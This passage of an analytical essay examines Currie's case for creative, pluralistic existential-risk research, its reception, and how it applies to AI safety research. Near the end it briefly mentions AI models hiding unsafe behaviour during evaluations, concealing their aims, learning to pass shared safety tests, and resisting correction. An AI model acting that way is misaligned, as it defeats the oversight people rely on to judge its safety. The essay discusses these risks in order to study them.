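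3. Obligates collect evidence with the sharpest method they know, and can publish once their total sharpness exceeds three times the landscape's ceiling. Omnivores choose the method furthest from those they have already used, and can publish once their polygon covers a fifth of the grid. Omnivores explore in two-fifths of their turns, obligates in one-eleventh.
4. After a set number of turns, some agents switch to whichever strategy has published more.

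Currie and Avin first found settings under which each strategy kept about half the population, and called the result a neutral landscape. Obligates took over when sharp methods were plentiful and close together, and omnivores took over when such methods were rare or scattered. These results mainly confirm that the model behaves as intended. Currie and Avin then made publication easier for one strategy at a time. The table compares some of the resulting totals with those from the unbiased neutral landscape.

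| Landscape | Easier publication for | Total sharpness | Total independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | Omnivores | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| Favours obligates | Neither | 11.37 | 0.17 |
| Favours obligates | Omnivores | 9.08 | 0.38 |
| Favours omnivores | Neither | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Favours omnivores | Obligates | 0.46 | 1.54 |

On the landscape that favours obligates, making publication easier for omnivores cut total sharpness by 20% and raised total independence by 124%. Currie and Avin suggest that a community may gain a lot by keeping at least a few researchers on the strategy less suited to its problem. Making publication harder for obligates had no clear effect on independence. Journal editors who want variety might therefore do better to relax the rules for the minority than to tighten them for the majority.

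The 124% increase in independence looks large because it started from a very small base. Even after the increase, the community produced well under half as much independence as on the neutral landscape. On the neutral landscape, where neither quantity started small, easier publication for omnivores reduced sharpness by 32% and raised independence by 38%, which is close to an even exchange. The two quantities have no common unit, as Currie and Avin acknowledge, so nobody can say whether the community was better off overall in either case.

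The last two rows are probably more relevant to existential risk, where the evidence is thin and scattered. Currie worries that science applies the standards of obligates to a problem that suits omnivores. When publication rules favoured obligates on such a landscape, independence fell by only 9%, and sharpness rose by 48%. A stronger bias might do more damage, but this result offers little support for the idea that unsuitable standards are ruinous.

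The model also assumes that the community agrees on which hypotheses matter and what counts as evidence for them. Existential-risk researchers often lack that agreement, which is unsurprising if they don't know which risks exist. Currie and Avin call the model too idealised for direct use in science policy. It is best read as showing that publication standards can change the kind of evidence a community produces, but not how large the effect would be in a real field.

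### Ideas that nobody has had

The most direct criticism of Currie's account comes from the philosopher Mike Schneider, whose *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020) draws on the physicist Carlo Rovelli's complaint about his own field. In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics* (2018), Rovelli attacks what he calls the "why not?" ideology, the view that any new idea deserves study as long as nobody has falsified it. He blames this attitude for a great deal of useless theoretical work. He argues that there are so many possibilities that a random jump is unlikely to land on a good one, and that people overrate their own imaginations, since what they consider wide speculation is mostly "rearrangements of old tunes".

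According to Rovelli, the radical ideas that worked came either from new data or from close study of successful theories. Kepler, who had been using ellipses as an approximation, was astonished that they fitted the motion of Mars better than his own model did. Copernicus and Einstein had little new data, but they noticed contradictions and unexplained coincidences in the theories they inherited. Rovelli calls Einstein conservative because he kept Galileo's principle that velocity is relative when others were ready to drop it.

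Schneider uses this to object to hot search. A hot searcher is more willing to try an improbable idea, but only one that somebody has already conceived. If everyone gives an idea zero probability, jumping among the other ideas won't reach it. Policies that promote hot search may therefore miss what matters most.

Suppose a researcher gives three ideas probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and has never thought of a fourth. In a cold search, the researcher might try each idea in proportion to its probability. In a hotter search, the researcher might try them in proportion to the square roots of those probabilities, or about 70%, 22% and 7% of the time. The two less likely ideas get more attention, but the fourth gets none, however hot the search becomes.

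Currie can't treat this as a side issue, because he built on Stanford's work, and Stanford was worried about theories that nobody has conceived. But a familiar idea can also be neglected, for example because it has fallen into a reputation trap, and bolder researchers would help there. An idea that has never occurred to anyone in one discipline may be routine in another, so a community with more varied members will be in Schneider's predicament less often.

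Rovelli's history is also open to dispute. Murphy (2026), in *Imagination and Creativity in the Scientific Realm*, cites the philosopher Mike Stuart's argument that Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies and Einstein's about a light beam broke the constraints that philosophers usually place on productive imagination. Rovelli's method would also be hard to apply to existential risk, because researchers have few data on unprecedented catastrophes and no highly successful theory of human extinction whose contradictions they could examine. This doesn't show that jumping works, and it may be that no method works very well.

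Schneider accepts that existential risk may be an exception to the objection, but says that we can't reliably tell. This seems fair, since researchers who don't know where the good answers are have no reason to expect distant ones to be better. But their uncertainty is a reason to try different approaches, because otherwise they may all fail together.

The objection also makes it more important to distinguish creative search from chaotic search, since the physicists Rovelli complains about would count as creative under Currie's definition. Currie suggests that considering how researchers update their priors might help, but doesn't develop the idea. In the podcast he says that palaeontologists throw everything at the wall to see what sticks, then adds that they are very good at choosing what to throw, a skill his definition leaves out.

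PhilArchive's list of works that cite Currie's paper includes no direct reply from him to Schneider. The closest is his *Science & Speculation* (2021), which he submitted seven months before Schneider's paper appeared in an online archive. In it, Currie argues that philosophers should judge a speculation by what it does for research and not only by how much evidence supports it. *wild thing*, an essay on the palaeontology blog Extinct, uses related work by Currie to sort speculation into three kinds. Productive speculation opens new routes to empirical knowledge, idle speculation leads nowhere, and egregious speculation undermines research, for instance by ignoring relevant facts.

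By that standard, a strange new extinction scenario would be worth pursuing if it gave researchers something to check. This is a reasonable way to tell creative search from chaos, but it doesn't address Schneider's main point, because researchers can only apply it to ideas that someone has already had.

### Do many methods require hot search?

Currie concludes from the comparisons with conservation biology and palaeontology that a science of existential risk should be multi-disciplinary, pluralistic and opportunistic. He says each of these involves a community that explores widely and doesn't pool, so the science should be creative. That follows fairly easily from his definition of a creative community. But his further claim that existential risk demands hot search doesn't follow, because cold searchers with different priors can also explore widely. For example, a volcanologist, an epidemiologist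 and a historian of war could each apply the standard methods of their own discipline to a collapse of the world's food supply.

The simulation doesn't fill this gap. Obligates and omnivores both explore by hopping to random points, but omnivores do it more often. The two differ mainly in the kind of evidence they want.

Using a wide range of methods doesn't guarantee a wide range of ideas. Twenty disciplines could all study engineered pandemics while nobody looked for risks that hadn't yet been identified. Unprecedented events and wild systems are good reasons to use many methods. Only second-order uncertainty is directly a reason to consider many possible risks, and even then Currie would like the search to be systematic. A methodical team could list everything that civilisation depends on and ask how each item might fail. This approach would be cold, but it could still turn up risks that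 nobody had considered.

Some of the work also suits cautious people. Murphy divides creativity into stages and argues that the qualities of Currie's mavericks belong mainly to the idea-generating stage. Others can acquire the expertise beforehand and assess the ideas afterwards, so a community can be creative even if no individual carries out every stage.

Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor (2023) point out that the mechanisms that keep a scientific community diverse can also do harm when they stop it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. A crisis discipline can't ignore that harm, because people need its advice before the research is complete.

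Researchers may still need some boldness, because if work across disciplines damages careers, joining such a project is risky even for someone who uses only standard methods. Incentives that punish individual risk-taking can therefore narrow the community's search, even if the community doesn't need its members to pursue long shots. A more modest remedy than rewarding long shots would be to create secure jobs and well-regarded journals for work across disciplines, which might provide much of the breadth that Currie wants.

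## How has the argument been received, and does it fit research on AI risk?

Currie argued for his conclusion in print before the full paper came out. In 2018 he and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced a special issue of the journal *Futures* on catastrophic and existential risk, and asked for more creativity, more disciplines and more applied work. They also wanted researchers to look beyond "knock out" events such as asteroid strikes and the arrival of a superintelligence. One paper in the issue, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, dealt with "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through several connected weaknesses. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh added that even sudden mass extinctions seem to have required ecological communities that had already lost resilience before the asteroid or the eruptions came.

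Their example of creativity was a paper on supervolcanoes that systematically assessed ambitious, untested ways to prevent an eruption or reduce its effects. In Currie's terms, this looks more like a cold search of a wide space than a hot one.

Aicardi and colleagues criticised the interest in AI in another paper in the issue, about the Human Brain Project. They called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and said it diverted attention from the social and ethical problems of specialised systems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that a strong focus on some risks can blind people to others. But they denied that the two kinds of work must compete, and suggested that dealing with near-term technology might help to avoid later dangers. The charge of prematurity is much less convincing now that general-purpose models do research work themselves. The worry about attention still applies,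 and the reply to it is a little too easy, because a grant spent on one kind of work can't also fund the other.

### The call for pluralism

Five years later, eighteen researchers took up Currie's language in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023). They wrote that the community should be "well adapted to its purposes", and that this requires a variety of methods, perspectives and values. The signatories had attended a workshop organised by CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

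They cite Currie for the claims that the study of many existential risks involves great uncertainty, that creativity is important under such uncertainty, and that converging on a single course of action may be imprudent. They add no new evidence for these claims. They also say, without a citation, that creativity thrives better in pluralistic communities than in homogeneous ones. This is close to true by definition if creativity just means wide coverage, but it needs support if it means that people in pluralistic communities have better ideas.

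The signatories go further than Currie on money and power. They want the whole community, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches get support, and they want more researchers from outside the United States and Northern Europe. They concede that this would take time and money from other things, require influential people to give up some power, create more conflict in the field, and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

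Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that provides much of the field's money and staff, raised three objections. The first was that the text was vague. One commenter asked for a list of neglected approaches that deserve another look and a list of those that are rightly neglected. Gideon Futerman, the principal author, admitted that the text was vague because so many people had to agree on it. He offered the examples of starting from society's vulnerabilities instead of particular hazards, and of developing a conservative political philosophy of existential risk in the tradition of Edmund Burke. His most useful example was a bet that a community with active discussions of both geoengineering and AI would have considered a pause in AI development much sooner.

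John Halstead, who had published a paper on geoengineering in the *Futures* issue, objected that nobody wants every kind of diversity. He doubted that the signatories would welcome more homophobes or nationalists, so he thought they should give a criterion for which kinds they wanted. Without one, he expected "diversity" to mean a shift towards left-wing environmental politics. Futerman denied having that aim, but agreed that the boundaries were hard to draw and left the community to work them out.

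Another commenter, who evidently knew CSER from the inside, pointed out that some dissenters are far more assertive than others and can crowd out quieter people with different unorthodox views. This complicates any attempt to promote creativity in Currie's sense, because a funder who backs the most visible critics of the mainstream may only give researchers a second set of ideas to cluster around.

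Futerman had already applied Currie's paper to the field in a November 2022 talk, posted online under a pseudonym as Deogin (2022), *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*. The talk contrasts "simple" and "complex" approaches. In the simple approach, researchers treat AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate hazards and look for how each could kill everyone. In the complex approach, they look for cascades and weak points in connected systems. Futerman feared that the culture and money of effective altruism were pushing researchers towards the simple approach, but didn't call it wrong.

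Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, replied that researchers should start with the simplest model and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault, since other people can check a simple model's insights more easily. Haydn Belfield answered by citing work on how island nations might survive a catastrophe, which had found that New Zealand produces plenty of food but moves it by road, and that the country had closed its only oil refinery. A list of hazards might well have left that out. Ord and Futerman agreed that the field needs both approaches, so they disagree only about how much of each it needs, which Currie's paper doesn't specify.

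### A similar demand by another route

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) asked for a more diverse field before the Statement did. They argue that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" combines three beliefs: that people should use technology to move beyond their present biology, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future usually matter most. Few people hold all three, so Cremer and Kemp think it dangerous to use these beliefs to decide what counts as a catastrophe and which remedies are acceptable.

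None of the 130 works they cite is by Currie. Their case for diversity rests instead on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform one even if its members are individually less accurate, and on Hélène Landemore, who extended this argument to democracies. Their argument is therefore separate from Currie's, but the two weren't developed independently, since Kemp worked at CSER and the reference list includes two papers from the *Futures* issue that Currie had introduced.

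Currie asks for more methods and more distant ideas, while Cremer and Kemp are more concerned with whose values count and who approves the risks. They also suggest a plausibility threshold to keep the field from devoting its resources to "highly improbable or fictional events". Such a threshold would exclude some of the distant solutions that a hot search is supposed to reach.

The paper's reception is better evidence for Currie than its contents. Cremer (2021), in the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, reported that the published text was version 28, that more than 20 people had reviewed it, and that some of them, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. Others agreed with the criticisms but asked Cremer and Kemp to keep them anonymous. In the comments, several people with influence over grants replied that such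 criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. The episode shows that researchers feared for their funding, which could discourage unorthodox work by itself, but not that funders punished anybody.

The two papers appeared together in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) is the second chapter, and *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (Currie 2024) is the fifth. The reprint suggests that people in the field consider Currie's paper worth teaching. But the direct literature is tiny, consisting mainly of Schneider's criticism, Futerman's talk and three footnotes in the Statement. Nobody in it has tested whether existential-risk researchers search too narrowly.

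### Does AI still have the four difficulties?

Research on AI safety has grown greatly since Currie wrote, and several recent studies describe its topics, methods and funding. These studies allow a rough test of his claims, though none is a response to him.

No AI system has come close to wiping out humanity, so researchers still have no precedent or data for the worst case. Developers now publish incidents in which their agents misbehaved, and researchers can study these lesser failures much as aviation investigators study near misses. It is unclear how much these cases reveal about a catastrophe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might harm all of civilisation. An advanced model may also hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a good result may be misleading.

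AI is only partly a "wild" system. Researchers can copy a model, give it the same task repeatedly and examine its internal workings, which makes it more like a laboratory fruit fly than a solar flare. Methodological obligates should do well at studying the model itself. But its users, the company that runs it and the institutions that depend on it are as entangled as any system Currie describes. Navaie adds that a model's possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them.

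Researchers also have a better idea of which questions to ask. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted the risks in papers on AI safety into 56 narrow categories, from collusion between AI agents to weaknesses of models that anyone can download. They sorted the risks in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with bias, injustice and other present harms, into another 60. Such lists make the work easier to divide, but they include only risks that somebody has already thought of, so Schneider's objection about unconceived ideas still applies.

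Public attention remains a difficulty, though a slightly different one from the false alarms Currie discusses. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that if people think AI safety is only about extinction, those who doubt that risk may resist safety measures in general. Like the problem of false alarms, this is mainly a reason to communicate carefully.

AI therefore fits Currie's description less closely than it did in 2019. The description applies least to the testable properties of existing models and most to what might happen when far more capable models interact with society.

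### Companies, patrons and preprints

Currie took his ten sources of conservatism from academic science, but much AI safety research happens elsewhere or under different rules. Peer review is the clearest case, because new safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts, which a referee who dislikes the work can't delay. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection for this reason.

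However, referees have become more important as the field has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers at the conferences studied) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Over the whole period, 97.1% of them appeared at mainstream AI conferences. Researchers who want a conventional career can now publish safety work at these conferences, which gives them the usual incentive to produce what reviewers like. Some topics are still rare despite this growth. The four machine-learning conferences that publish most of the safety research had only 30 papers on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics.

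Funding is concentrated, but not in the way Currie had in mind. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the biggest funder "by far", and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A private donor doesn't need a panel's approval, and in that respect this resembles the patronage that Stanford describes. But with one dominant patron instead of many different ones, the range of research depends heavily on the judgement of a small staff.

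There are other sources of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of a single safety institute, including a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Small grants for unproven people look less secure. Manifund's bulletin describes a fund that historically gave individuals and new projects about $6 million a year in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but is now in transition and may pay late. Manifund warns that the bulletin's figures are often best guesses.

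The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 grants to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. Currie might call this pooling, but it might also be a sensible response to where the danger lies. AI is also a broad enough subject to include many different approaches.

Researchers inside companies escape some of Currie's ten sources of conservatism. They don't write grant applications with explicit success criteria, and they may not need journal articles to keep their jobs. But their employers have products to sell and secrets to protect, which may be a source of conservatism that Currie's list leaves out. The closest evidence concerns AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular and favour recent work more strongly. That is compatible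 with a narrow search, but citation habits measure this only indirectly. None of these studies measures the job market, training or inheritance between laboratories, which are three of Currie's other sources.

### How widely do safety researchers search?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review looks at first like evidence against Currie. They began with 2,783 papers, kept 383, and found eight broad types of risk and many kinds of method, including algorithms, simulations, proofs, benchmarks and philosophical arguments. They conclude that AI safety is already much broader than its association with extinction suggests, and call for a pluralistic view of the field.

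The breadth depends partly on the search terms, which included words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The largest group of papers therefore deals with noisy data and outliers, a long-standing engineering problem. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, contains the papers on agents that resist correction and on superintelligence. The review also ends in November 2023 and excludes the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. It shows that AI safety in the broad sense uses many methods, but provides little evidence about the part Currie was writing about.

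Disciplinary boundaries are easier to measure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

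Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study used a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model placed 95.4% in the "disengaged" group, with low scores on both. The researchers' own scores agreed only modestly with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of their judgements. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the share is so large that this matters little. Participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design a system, appeared almost only in ethics papers. Circuit analysis, which traces how a network computes its answers, appeared only in safety papers.

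Currie would probably regret this separation, since a methodological omnivore would borrow from both fields. But it isn't evidence that the community as a whole searches narrowly. Two groups that ignore each other may cover more ground than one group that agrees, as in the models where limited communication stops everyone from settling too soon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separation can preserve diverse ideas, but it also means the fields combine less of their evidence. None of the 59 papers that genuinely joined the two fields dealt with robustness against attacks, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

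Navaie's diagnosis seems to support the opposite conclusion. He wants AI safety to adopt extreme rigour and "very conservative inference", because a small chance of failure may conceal a catastrophe. None of the ten papers in his pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish how common such checks are, although Navaie calculates an upper limit of about 28%.

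The two positions are compatible because Navaie is conservative about accepting that a system is safe, while Currie wants boldness in deciding what to investigate. A community could search widely for ways a model might fail and still demand strong evidence before ruling any of them out. The positions would conflict only if journals or funders demanded equally strong evidence from early, exploratory work, which is the kind of mismatch Currie and Avin simulated.

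### The case for concentrating

If the problems in AI risk are better defined than those in other existential risks, and researchers have less time to solve them, a wide search may be unnecessary or too slow. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes a benefit and a risk of pursuing many theories. Scientists who follow apparent success can discard excellent ideas, so a variety of theories is a useful hedge. But the number of possible theories is vast, and a community that pursues too many may make no progress on any.

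In a made-up example, sixty researchers can work on ten approaches at once or on two at a time. Each approach needs 30 person-years of effort and has an independent 20% chance of working. If the researchers spread out evenly, with six on each approach, they finish nothing for five years. If they put 30 on each of two approaches at a time, they finish two a year. After two years they have tried four, and the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

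If no more than six people can usefully work on the same approach, every approach takes five years however many people join it. Researchers then have a 36% chance of success within five years if they crowd into two approaches, and an 89% chance if they spread out. Concentrating researchers on a few approaches helps when extra people speed up the work and the deadline is close, but it wastes effort when they mostly duplicate one another.

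It also requires some way to tell whether an approach has worked. Engineers who defend a model against a known trick for bypassing its restrictions can try the trick again. Researchers have no equally direct way to check whether a model is concealing its aims, and if they all rely on the same test, a model that has learned to pass it could mislead all of them.
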